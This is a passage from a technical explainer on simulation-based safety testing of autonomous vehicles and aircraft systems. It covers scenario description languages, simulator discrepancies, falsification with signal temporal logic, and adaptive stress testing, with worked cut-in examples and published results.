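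Testers can also use the DSL to specify how much testing is enough. For example, a tester could use the `cover` statement, described in ASAM's *7.5 Coverage*, to divide the gaps into four 10-metre ranges and ask for 50 cut-ins in each. A tool then counts the runs in each range and reports what is missing. The count shows which values the tests included, but not what one may conclude from that coverage.

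### Scenic

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language: running the same program repeatedly gives different results, with probabilities that the author has specified. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, describe a program's output as a scene, which is the starting arrangement of objects, together with rules for how the simulated road users behave afterwards. They have also applied Scenic to a Boeing aircraft navigation system in a flight simulator. Here is the cut-in, with `LearnedPolicy`, `FollowLane`, `ChangeLane` and `pointInNextLane` standing for code defined elsewhere:

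```
v        = Range(25, 35)    # speed of the test car, m/s
slower   = Range(0, 15)     # how much slower the other car is, m/s
gap      = Range(5, 50)     # metres left when it crosses the line
duration = Range(2, 6)      # seconds the lane change takes
start    = gap + slower * duration / 2

behavior CutIn():
    do FollowLane(v - slower) until (distance from self to ego) <= start
    do ChangeLane(duration)

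ego   = new Car with speed v, with behavior LearnedPolicy()
other = new Car at pointInNextLane(start + 2 * slower),
        with speed v - slower, with behavior CutIn()
require gap > slower ** 2 / 20
terminate after 20 seconds
```

`Range` draws a value uniformly at random from the given range. The `require` line is a hard requirement that removes cut-ins in which even a car braking at 10 m/s² without delay would hit the other car.

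Scenic's *Scene Generation* explains that the software applies such requirements by rejection sampling. It draws all the random values, checks the requirements, and starts again if any of them fails. In the sketch it rejects about 2% of draws. Gap and closing speed are no longer independent in the remaining draws, because short gaps occur only with low closing speeds. Strict requirements can make sampling slow, and impossible ones would make it run forever unless the number of attempts is limited. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts per scene for the reasonable scenarios they tried, which took a few seconds.

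A soft requirement applies only some of the time. For example, `require[0.9] gap > 15` makes Scenic enforce the condition for 90% of scenes. That percentage is a minimum for how many scenes satisfy the condition. Many of the other scenes satisfy it by chance, so about 98% of all cut-ins would have a gap above 15 metres.

| | What it fixes | What it leaves open | What it implies about probability |
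|---|---|---|---|
| XML sketch | Starting positions and speeds, the trigger, the lane change | The policy's driving, vehicle physics, the pass criterion | Nothing, unless a second file adds distributions |
| DSL sketch | The order of events and the limits on values | All of the above, and the choice of values within the limits | Nothing: the software decides how often each value occurs |
| Scenic sketch | A distribution for each parameter and rules for the other car | The policy's driving, vehicle physics, the pass criterion | Nearly all gaps from 5 to 50 metres are equally likely |

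The distribution in the Scenic sketch is explicit but not necessarily realistic. Even after the `require` line removes the impossible cases, just over 20% of cut-ins have a gap below 15 metres, compared with 10% in the recorded-traffic example. The difference does no harm if the tester only wants to find failures, as with VerifAI, a search tool that accepts Scenic programs. To estimate a failure rate, the tester would need to replace `Range` with distributions fitted to data.

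### When the cut-in never happens

None of the sketches controls the policy, but in the XML and Scenic versions the other car changes lanes only once the policy's car is within 35 metres. Suppose the policy has learned to slow down when traffic in the next lane is slower. It brakes early and matches the other car's speed while still 40 metres behind, so the other car never changes lanes. ASAM's *8.4 Storyboard element execution* specifies that an event stays on standby until its trigger fires. After 20 seconds the run ends without a violation, and a script that only counts violations records a pass.

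A milder reaction changes the test without preventing it. If the policy slows from 30 to 25 m/s before the trigger fires, the other car crosses the line with 27.5 metres left instead of 20. The policy has then faced an easier test than the 20-metre cut-in described in the file.

A tester can also cause this problem by accident. OpenSCENARIO XML lets testers require a condition to change from false to true, which the standard calls a rising edge. Under ASAM's *7.6 Conditions and triggers*, such a condition never counts as fulfilled the first time the simulator checks it. If the tester moves the other car's starting position from 55 to 30 metres ahead, the distance is already below 35 metres at the first check and stays below it as the cars approach each other, so the cut-in never begins.

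Longer chains of events are more fragile. In a demonstration by Gamage and Gamage, a lorry cuts in front of the test car and slows down. The lorry brakes to a halt only after the test car has changed lanes and the test car's script has sent a signal called `CRASH_AVOIDED`. This works because the researchers scripted both vehicles. A learned policy might stay in its lane and brake, in which case the signal would never be sent and the lorry would not halt.

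The remedy is to measure each run afterwards, as if it were a recording of real traffic. A program can check whether the other car entered the lane and calculate the actual gap and closing speed when it crossed the line. If 3,000 random runs all pass but the cut-in happened in only 2,000, the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate at 0.15% per cut-in, not 0.1%. The other 1,000 runs are evidence about how the policy handles slower cars in the next lane, where keeping back may be good driving, but they provide little evidence about its response to a cut-in.

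With Scenic's `require eventually`, a scenario's author can require the other car to enter the lane at some point, and Scenic discards every run in which it does not. But the policy's behaviour affects which runs are kept. A cautious policy that prevents most cut-ins will be judged on the few it could not prevent, while a bolder policy will be judged on a wider and possibly easier mix. Their failure rates are not directly comparable unless the tester also reports how many runs Scenic discarded.

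### The same file in two simulators

ASAM says that even a clear, standardised description will not necessarily give the same results in different simulators. One reason is that simulators may support only part of the standard. ScenarioRunner, the tool that runs scenarios in the open-source simulator CARLA, supports OpenSCENARIO 1.0, with exceptions listed in its *OpenSCENARIO Support*. The company TIER IV supports much of version 1.2 in its own simulator, according to its own *OpenSCENARIO Support*.

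These limits affect the cut-in. ScenarioRunner requires the target lane to be given relative to the car changing lanes, such as "one lane to the right". TIER IV's simulator accepts only an absolute lane, such as "lane 1", and reports a syntax error otherwise. It also rejects the sinusoidal path in the sketch. Tenbrock and colleagues found similar incompatibilities in 2021 and generated separate files for CARLA and a second simulator, esmini.

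A simulator that accepts a file but runs a different scenario is worse than one that reports an error, because the error at least alerts the tester. ScenarioRunner, for example, makes every lane change linear, whatever shape the file specifies. Half a second into a three-second lane change, a car on a linear path has moved 17% of the way across, compared with 7% on a sinusoidal one. The policy may therefore detect the cut-in sooner and pass the test more easily.

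TIER IV's simulator measures time headway between the cars' reference points, even when the scenario file specifies bumper to bumper. Suppose the file starts the lane change at a headway of 1.17 seconds, which is 35 metres at 30 m/s. If the cars are identical and 5 metres long, the gap between their bumpers is 30 metres. The other car crosses the line with 15 metres left, and the policy fails with a gap of 1.7 metres. It would have passed with 6.7 metres if the simulator had measured headway from bumper to bumper.

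A simulator that checks triggers ten times a second can also start this lane change up to a metre late, which is enough to reverse a close verdict. Driver and vehicle models differ between simulators because the file does not contain them. *Automatic Traffic Scenario Conversion from OpenSCENARIO to CommonRoad* (2023) lists computer hardware as another influence and notes that it is hard to know how an OpenSCENARIO scenario will unfold without simulating it.

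*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) measured how much such differences matter. The researchers tested a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and replayed critical scenarios from each simulator in the other. The system had detected the pedestrian in 164 dangerous PreScan scenarios. In Pro-SiVIC, 100 of these (61%) were no longer dangerous, because the car and the pedestrian did not come close enough. Of the scenarios in which the system had failed to detect the pedestrian in PreScan, it succeeded in 45 in Pro-SiVIC, and another 106 were no longer dangerous.

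These figures probably overstate how much the two simulators disagree on ordinary scenarios. The researchers had searched for critical situations, and a situation that is barely critical in one simulator may well not be critical in another. Both simulators may also have improved since 2020. But testers often search for failures in the same way, so they should expect some of the failures they find to disappear in a second simulator.

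Scenic's developers make a stronger claim about portability. They ran the same driving program in two simulators, CARLA and LGSVL, and say that programs written with Scenic's general driving library will work in any simulator that supports the library. That means only that the program will run. The physics comes from the simulator, so the distance left after braking may differ between simulators.

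To repeat a run, an assessor needs the scenario file and also the road map, the simulator's version and settings, the models of the other road users, the random seed and the exact version of the policy.

### Scenario code from language models

Writing these files by hand is slow, and several research systems use language models to do it. Gamage and Gamage list four, including Text2Scenario and Chat2Scenario, that generate scripts from plain language or traffic data with models such as GPT-4. They point out that these systems focus on writing the script and rely on other software to execute it faithfully.

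A script can be valid and still describe the wrong event. Suppose a language model is asked for a car that cuts in 20 metres ahead. It might set the trigger to 20 metres when it should be 35, because the gap closes by 15 metres before the car crosses the line. The car would then cross only 5 metres ahead, causing a crash that hardly any controller could avoid. If the model set a rising-edge trigger to 60 metres instead, the cut-in would never begin and the policy would pass. The standard XML check would accept both scripts because it covers only syntax.

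The error rate of such a system therefore depends on what its developers count as an error. Suppose that out of 100 generated scripts, 95 are valid, 85 of those run, and 70 produce the requested cut-in. A developer could report a success rate of 95%, but a tester could use only 70 of the scripts. To find out which 70, the tester has to run them all and compare the measured gap, speeds and duration with the original request.

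## Falsification, the search for any failure

When a scenario file gives ranges, falsification automatically chooses which values to run. The tester supplies a simulator f, a set X of permitted inputs and a requirement. The search succeeds when it finds an x in X for which f(x) violates the requirement. An input can include starting conditions, such as the initial gap, and signals that vary over time, such as the other car's acceleration.

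### Scoring a run

Pass and fail verdicts give a search little to work with. A cut-in that leaves 36 metres and one that leaves 2.1 metres both pass, although the second is much closer to a failure. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, supplies a score as well as a verdict. In STL, "the gap always stays above 2 metres" becomes, for a 20-second run,

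G[0,20] (gap > 2).

The G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment in the interval. At any one moment the margin is gap − 2. The robustness value of the run, ρ, is the smallest of these margins:

ρ = min (gap(t) − 2), for t from 0 to 20 seconds.

Two cut-ins each have a closing speed of 10 m/s. As before, the policy starts to brake after half a second and slows at 6 m/s², so the gap stops shrinking after about 2.2 seconds.

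| Seconds after entry | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry at 20 m | 20.0 | 15.0 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 − 2 = +4.7 |
| Entry at 15 m | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 − 2 = −0.3 |

The first trace passes by 4.7 metres and the second fails by 0.3.

Longer formulas follow similar rules. "Eventually" takes the largest margin over time, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so a run in which A never happens, such as one without a cut-in, satisfies it.

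Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, handle this by scoring the two halves of each rule separately. Their rules for ships have the form "if another vessel is on a crossing course, give way". Until the ships meet, the search looks for an encounter. After that, it looks for a violation of the rule. They add a large constant to the score of every run without an encounter, so those runs rank last.

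### The search loop

The search proposes parameter values, simulates the run, computes ρ, and uses the scores so far to propose new values. It stops when ρ falls below zero or the budget runs out.

Suppose the search varies only the gap and the closing speed. It starts with 40 metres and 5 m/s, which scores +33.4. It then tries a shorter gap and a higher closing speed, 30 metres and 10 m/s, which scores +14.7. Continuing in the same direction, it gets +5.0 at 25 metres and 12 m/s, and −0.6 at 22 metres and 13 m/s. This fourth run is a failure that a car that braked sooner would have avoided. The search found it without any knowledge of how the policy works.

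Methods differ mainly in how they choose the next run.

| Method | How it chooses the next run | When it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | Draws a new input and ignores all earlier scores | Failures are rare: if they fill 1/10,000 of X, it needs 10,000 runs on average |
| Simulated annealing | Changes the current input slightly, keeps improvements and sometimes keeps a worse input | The scores have many separate dips, or the settings suit a different problem |
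| Cross-entropy | Draws a batch from a distribution, refits the distribution to the lowest-scoring runs and repeats | The distribution narrows around one dip while the failure lies in another |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to the scores, then tries inputs where the model predicts a low score or is very uncertain | There are many dimensions, or the score jumps abruptly |
| Evolutionary search | Keeps the best inputs in a population and varies them | The whole population settles in one dip |
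| Tree search | Builds a run step by step, branching from intermediate states | Failures occupy a tiny part of the state space, or the simulator cannot resume from a saved state |

Simulated annealing accepts a change that raises ρ by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. It accepts a 2-metre increase 37% of the time at T = 2 but only 2% of the time at T = 0.5, so it can escape a shallow local minimum early on.

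Bayesian optimisation needs few runs, but fitting its model takes time. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) recommends it when each simulation requires a lot of computation. Tree search can save time when two runs begin identically, because their shared first seconds need to be simulated only once. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026) uses tree search to test an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural controller, and reports that the method outperformed the alternatives tested.

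Every method that follows the score has trouble when the score is flat. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes this problem in a simulated automatic gearbox, which must stay in a newly selected gear for 2.5 seconds. Because gears are whole numbers, the score stays at levels such as 0.5 until it suddenly drops. Three language models proposed inputs, with up to 100 runs per trial. None found a violation for first gear, although violations exist, and only one found a violation for fourth gear, in one trial out of ten. The same problem occurs if a score records only whether a detector reported a car. Scoring the detector's confidence instead would give the search gradual changes to follow.

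Mixed units cause a different problem. Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h and its engine below 4,750 rpm. At 110 km/h and 3,000 rpm, the margins are 10 and 1,750, and ρ is the smaller one, 10. The engine could speed up by 1,700 rpm without changing ρ. Testers can rescale both margins to a range from 0 to 1 if they know how far each quantity can vary. ForeSee, a falsification tool, instead measures only selected parts of the formula and treats the others as true or false.

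The number of dimensions depends partly on the tester. A computer cannot search over every possible acceleration curve, so testers usually specify values at a few control points and let the software fill in the rest. With ten possible values at each of 20 points, there are 10²⁰ curves. Using fewer points makes the search easier but can exclude the inputs that cause the failure. How the software fills in the curve also affects the result. For the first-gear requirement, random search found a violation in all ten trials, after 20.5 runs on average, when the inputs changed in steps, but in only one of ten when the teams could choose the shape of the inputs.

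### Tools and neural perception

S-TaLiRo and Breach are long-established toolboxes for MATLAB, an engineering software package. Each runs the simulation, computes the robustness value and offers a choice of search methods. Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo. Other research groups have built new search methods on both toolboxes, and many published results therefore rely on the same underlying code.

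VerifAI was designed for systems with learned components. The tester defines a space of meaningful features, such as another car's colour and the angle of the sun, and can describe it with a Scenic program. VerifAI samples this space instead of searching over pixels, and collects the failures in a table for analysis or retraining.

Even so, a search that varies the traffic and the images together can become very large. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia introduced compositional falsification in 2017 to split it up. The tester first replaces the neural detector with two simple stand-ins, one perfect and one very poor. For the cut-in, the poor one might report the car half a second late. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the policy needs a gap of at least 15.3 metres to keep its 2 metres with the perfect detector, and at least 20.3 metres with the late one. Detector errors therefore decide the result only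 between 15.3 and 20.3 metres, since the policy fails at smaller gaps even with perfect detection and passes at larger ones even with the delay.

The tester can search for images of cars in that range that the detector misses, without simulating any driving. Full simulations then check whether the misses cause a violation, since the tracking software may compensate for a brief miss. The method works only if the poor stand-in performs at least as badly as the real detector. A detector that loses the car for a full second would cause a failure at 25 metres, which is outside the range this tester searched.

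### Results on neural controllers

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, compares falsifiers on shared problems. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. Teams submit the inputs they found, and an organiser replays them.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes two systems with neural controllers. In the first, a network holds a levitating magnet at a target position. Whenever the magnet strays too far, it must return within two seconds and stay near the target for another second. A second version of this requirement allows a larger error, so violations are harder to find. A third requirement combines three conditions on the magnet's position. The table shows the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those trials in brackets. All tools had to use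 inputs that change in steps.

| Tool | Search method | Standard version | Larger error allowed | Three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random search | 10 (277) | Not reported | 8 (457) |
| ARIsTEO | Search on a fast approximate model | 10 (129) | 4 (358) | 10 (142) |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with hand-written hints | 10 (53) | 1 (305) | 10 (228) |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the formula, evolutionary search over inputs | 10 (127) | 5 (809) | 0 |
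| GLLMPro | Language model (GPT-5) | 10 (158) | 10 (170) | Not reported |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation | 10 (76) | 0 | 10 (144) |

No tool is best on every problem. Bayesian optimisation did well on two versions and found nothing on the third, while ForeSee failed on a problem that random search solved in eight trials. The organisers' checker did not confirm the ARIsTEO and ATheNA results. ATheNA's hints also came from people who had studied each model, so its numbers partly reflect their insight. The problems are also small. The magnet search chooses only three target positions, far fewer values than a camera image contains.

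In the second system, a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, controls a steam condenser. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. No 2026 entrant found a violation, but this does not show that the controller is safe. According to the 2025 results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce, a tool called FReaK found violations in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, approximates the system with a linear model and calculates which inputs bring that model closest to a violation.

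*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) reports that a local search on a steam condenser lowered the robustness value from 0.206 to 0.0003, which is close to a failure but still a pass.

Language models can use information that numerical methods ignore, such as the names of inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues asked one to make a simulated car exceed a speed of 120 within 20 seconds. When the prompt gave the inputs only as numbered dimensions, a small model needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one trial of ten. When the prompt named them "throttle" and "brake", the model succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. With a larger model, their method beat the best 2025 competition tools on 14 of 21 requirements, but on the standard magnet problem it succeeded in only one trial of ten. They capped the search at 100 simulations,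 so a longer one might have done better.

### When the search finds nothing

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a common convention of counting a system as safe "if no failure is found during a finite exploration". That conclusion follows only with a further assumption about the exploration. Pedrielli and colleagues call falsifiers "best-effort methods" and consider their lack of guarantees a major obstacle to using them in certification.

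Suppose the developers repair the policy so that it keeps its 2 metres in every avoidable cut-in except when a car enters between 40 and 41 metres ahead, where a reflection hides the car until it is too late to brake. Scores on either side of this band are high, so an optimiser that follows falling scores moves towards short gaps and may use all its runs there. Uniform random draws between 5 and 50 metres land in the band once in 45 runs on average, and 200 draws would miss it only about 1% of the time. The optimiser is therefore worse than random sampling at finding this failure, and a search in which it finds no failures gives no bound on the failure rate.

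Some methods do offer a guarantee after an unsuccessful search, each on its own assumptions:

- **Uniform random sampling** supports the 3/n rule if the draws are independent. The bound applies to the share of X that fails.
- **Convergence proofs** show that certain optimisers, such as simulated annealing with slow enough cooling, eventually reach the lowest score. They set no deadline, so they say nothing about a search that stops after 1,500 runs.
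- **Conformal partitioning** divides X into regions and uses the errors of earlier predictions to bound the scores in each. The tester must fix the sampling distribution in advance, and the bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way.
- **Probabilistic branch and bound** samples at random within regions and concentrates on the worst ones. It bounds the error in its map of, say, the lowest-scoring 1% of X, which may or may not contain failures.
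- **Part-X**, the method of Pedrielli and colleagues, fits a separate statistical model to the scores in each region. It estimates how much of X fails, assuming that the score is continuous within small neighbourhoods and that the models fit.

A proven limit on how quickly the score can change between neighbouring inputs would also support a bound.

The first and simplest guarantee bounds the share of the input space that leads to failure, but it is easy to misread as a bound on how often failures happen on the road. In the speeding-car problem, with free choice of input shape, random search found no violation in ten trials of 1,500 runs each. By the 3/n rule, at most 0.02% of the input space leads to failure. That is probably true, yet anyone can produce a failure by holding the accelerator down for 20 seconds. Random inputs almost never do this, but an impatient driver might.

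Part-X's results show how a guarantee can fail when its assumptions do not hold. For the second-gear version of the gearbox requirement, Khandait and colleagues list Part-X's 95% upper bound on the failing share of the input space as zero, yet Part-X found violations in all ten trials. Random search needed 74 runs on average to find a violation, which suggests that about 1.3% of the space fails. They do not analyse the discrepancy. Flat gear scores are a plausible cause, because a model fitted to identical positive scores will predict the same score elsewhere.

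Testers may also want to choose the requirement after seeing the data, for example the largest gap that the policy always kept. This normally invalidates a statistical bound. Blohm (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Black Box Systems*, derives sample sizes that cover every requirement in a chosen class at once, so testers do not need new samples for each one.

It therefore makes sense to use part of the budget to search for failures and the rest to support the bound with a random sample drawn independently of the search results.

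### Failures that no driver could avoid

Minimising the score leads the search towards the most violent collision that X allows. In the cut-in scenario, that is the 5-metre cut-in, where no brakes can prevent a collision. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that falsifiers tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and leave the others unexplored. Finding the same unavoidable collision repeatedly does not help improve the policy.

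The difficulty appears in slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America as a question: "Never crash" unless what? One answer is to write the exception into the requirement. For the cut-in, the policy must keep a gap of at least 2 metres if the gap at entry exceeds s²/20 + 2, where s is the closing speed. This threshold is the limit from the Scenic sketch plus the required 2 metres.

Another answer is to restrict the other traffic. Müller and colleagues require the other ship to obey its own traffic rules, so that the controller is responsible for any violation. Corso and colleagues describe a softer version, which adds a penalty to the score when simulated drivers break traffic laws. Both make the failures more useful, but real drivers break traffic laws. Zhang and colleagues argue that an automated driving system should tolerate some misbehaviour by others, and that worse behaviour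 falls outside the ODD. They concede that this boundary may be vague, since nobody has a method for defining an ODD completely.

Limiting the scenarios a search can try can hide a real weakness in the policy. If the search excludes cut-ins below 15 metres because careful drivers avoid them, it will never show what the policy does at 14 metres, where a quicker response would have kept a safe distance. It is safer to let the search find such cases and classify them afterwards as avoidable, unavoidable or physically impossible. A fault in the simulator may also cause a failure. A search that weights runs by their probability would favour more ordinary cut-ins.

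### Training on the failures

Developers naturally want to train a controller on the failures a search finds. Müller and colleagues do this continuously. In each round, they search for encounters in which the current controller breaks the rules, replace the oldest scenarios in a training pool with these encounters, and train the controller on random draws from the pool. In tests with two vessels on the open sea, this produced more relevant training scenarios and more consistent compliance with the rules.

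Retraining a controller on the failures that a search finds is a good way to improve it, but it changes what later tests can show. Suppose a search finds 200 failing cut-ins, the developers retrain the policy on them, and 195 now pass. This shows only that the retraining worked on those 200. Repeating the search is not an independent test, because the policy has now trained on the kind of failure that this search tends to find. If the first search missed a failure caused by a reflection at 40 metres, the policy could still have that failure, and the second search would probably miss it too.

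An independent test needs scenarios that had no influence on training, preferably drawn from both random sampling and a different search method. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes a similar separation for software written by AI agents. The verifier gives the builder a minimal example of each failure but withholds the test code and any suggested fix. It then runs the full set of tests on the repaired version, and the process repeats for a limited number of rounds. Under the same arrangement, the driving policy's developers would receive the failing cut-in but not the program that generated it.

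The limit on rounds matters because each round is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose developers train 20 versions of the policy, each of which fails in an average of one in 1,000 cut-ins, and test each version on a new random sample of 3,000 cut-ins. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 64%. If the developers release that version and report only its 3,000 successful runs, the 3/n rule no longer gives 95% confidence.

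## Adaptive stress testing, the search for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most probable failure under a stated model of the disturbances, so it tends to avoid extremes such as the 5-metre cut-in. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) define the task mathematically in *Adaptive Stress Testing*.

Let xₜ be the disturbance at time step t, and sₜ the state of the simulation at that step. The task is to choose the disturbances that maximise

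p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T)

among all sequences that end in failure. Multiplying the terms assumes that, given the state, each disturbance is independent of earlier ones.

### One jolt or four nudges

Suppose the disturbance is an error in the policy's estimate of the gap during a cut-in. The error is normally distributed with a standard deviation (sigma) of 1 metre, and the simulator draws a new one at every step. A single overestimate of 4 metres makes the policy brake too late, and so do four successive overestimates of 1.5 metres. The probability density of an error e is proportional to exp(−e²/2), so over four steps:

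- One 4-sigma jolt and three steps without error give exp(−16/2) = e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003.
- Four 1.5-sigma nudges give exp(−4 × 2.25/2) = e⁻⁴·⁵, or about 0.011.

The nudges have about 33 times the probability density, although their errors add up to 6 metres instead of 4, because squaring gives one large error more weight than several small ones.

To find such sequences automatically, AST treats testing as a game in which the tester makes one move, a disturbance, at each time step. Lee and colleagues define the reward as follows:

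- If the run ends in failure, the tester receives a fixed bonus, which may be zero.
- If it ends without failure, the tester loses the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.
- At every other step, the tester receives log p(xₜ | sₜ).

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failing sequence with the highest total is also the most probable one. In the example, the jolt lowers the total by 8 points and the nudges lower it by 4.5, leaving out a constant that is the same for both. The penalty for not reaching a failure has to be larger than these deductions. A run without any errors that ended 3 metres from failure and lost only 3 points would score higher than both failures, so later versions add a large constant to the penalty.

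Densities are hard to compare between sequences of different lengths because the comparison depends on the unit of measurement. If the tester measures the errors in centimetres instead of metres, the density at every step becomes 100 times smaller, so the density of a longer sequence shrinks by a larger factor.

### Four ways to search

**Monte Carlo tree search** builds a tree in which each branch is a disturbance. It starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

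average total reward + c × √(ln N / n),

where N counts visits to the current node, n counts visits to the branch, and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected branches. When it reaches a new node, it completes the run with random disturbances and uses the result to update the averages along the path. Because disturbances can take endless values, the search limits how quickly it adds branches. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits.

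The method also works when the search cannot access the simulator's internal state. The search chooses seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly, and it can return to any earlier point by replaying the same seeds.

**Deep reinforcement learning** trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, whereas tree search treats each node separately. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search and found them more efficiently, so the "most likely failure" found can depend on the solver.

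When no useful miss distance is available, rewarding probable disturbances can teach the tester to do nothing unusual and never reach a failure. **Go-Explore** helps by keeping an archive of states it has reached, returning to a promising one and exploring from there. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, used it to find failures at a pedestrian crossing without measuring the distance between car and pedestrian. Other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve these scenarios.

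**The backward algorithm** uses failures found in a fast, less accurate simulator to find failures in a more accurate one, as in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021). Replaying a failure in the second simulator may not reproduce it, as the pedestrian-detection tests in PreScan and Pro-SiVIC showed. The algorithm instead starts the accurate simulator near the end of the failing run, where only a few disturbances remain to be chosen. Once it has learned to cause a failure from there, it moves the starting point back a little and repeats until it reaches the beginning of the run. This reduces use of the accurate simulator, but the algorithm has no starting point for failures that occur only in that simulator.

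### Near mid-air collisions

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is a lookup table, not a learned controller. Its developers used a probabilistic model of aircraft movements to score each possible instruction in each situation, and stored the scores. Other engineers have trained neural networks to replace such tables, and those networks are now a common subject of formal proofs.

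Lee and colleagues stress-tested prototypes of ACAS X during its development. In their simulator, every aircraft carries the system, and pilots obey the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search controls how the pilots fly when they are not following an instruction. The probabilities of these maneuvers come from a model fitted to radar recordings of American airspace.

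AST searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. Random sampling found none in the same computing time. In one of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In the other 82, either no near mid-air collision was possible or the search missed it, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell which from the result.

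The 18% is the share of encounters in which AST could find some path to a collision, however improbable, so it is much higher than a collision rate. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near mid-air collisions in about 0.017%, roughly a thousandth of AST's figure, compared with 0.022% for TCAS.

With three aircraft, AST found collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of those 25, the aircraft exchanged conflicting messages and were all told to follow the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this weakness and were working on it.

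Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X and TCAS by running them in parallel simulators with the same random seeds and rewarding the search when one system failed and the other did not. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each.

| Failing system | Collision runs | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X only | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS only | 39 | 22 |

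The result, like that of the random simulations, favours ACAS X. The number of encounters is a better comparison than the number of runs, because several runs from one encounter may be near-copies. The individual failures also show a trade-off. ACAS X alerts pilots later, which avoids unnecessary alarms but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending quickly.

### Flight plans and taxiways

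*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. The paper does not describe the software as learned. A failure was a turn whose stated length differed from the length calculated from its angle and radius. Each method tried 5,000 flight plans from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

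| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random routes from a navigation database | 0 | None |
| Random waypoints | 5 | Run 128 |
| Cross-entropy search | 24 | Run 249 |
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | Run 61 |

The 4,394 failures include repeats of the same faults, because once AST finds a failure, it searches nearby for more probable versions. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. A more informative example had two waypoints about 486 feet apart, which made the predicted turn continue about 3 nautical miles too far. The database result suggests that such plans are rare among published routes. By the 3/n rule, at most 0.06% of routes drawn in that way would fail.

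Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied AST to a learned controller. The controller is a neural network that steers a simulated Cessna along a taxiway at 5 m/s, using one image per second from a camera on the wing. *SAVER* (2024) uses the same set-up under the name TaxiNet.

The controller first passed 400 random simulations under four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline. AST then altered the images to try to push it more than 10 metres away. Each image has 128 pixels even after shrinking, which is too many to search one by one. At each step, the search therefore chose only how much pixel brightness could change and which way to push the steering. Marabou, a program normally used to prove properties of neural networks, then calculated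 the pixel changes with the greatest effect.

The search found no failure when it could change brightness by 2.7% of the full range, but it found one at 2.8%. At 3.5%, pushing constantly to the left was not enough, so the search turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, across a gap between the dashes of the centreline. Julian and colleagues repeated this attack from other starting points, and only the runs that crossed between dashes reached the edge of the taxiway. The developers therefore learned of a specific weakness that had not appeared in 400 clean runs.

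The failure at 3.5% is very improbable under the model AST used. The reported likelihoods imply a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range, so the sequence consists of 21 successive 3.5-sigma disturbances. Marabou also computed these disturbances to mislead the network. Julian and colleagues suggest testing skid marks and reflective puddles next, which would be more informative about the failures a real aircraft might meet.

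### A lorry, a ship and normal traffic

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied AST to the planner of a commercial self-driving lorry from Torc Robotics. The planner chooses the lorry's path by rules and optimisation. As another vehicle cut in, the tester added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. The standard deviation of the errors along the road was 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle, or 1.4 metres at 20 metres.

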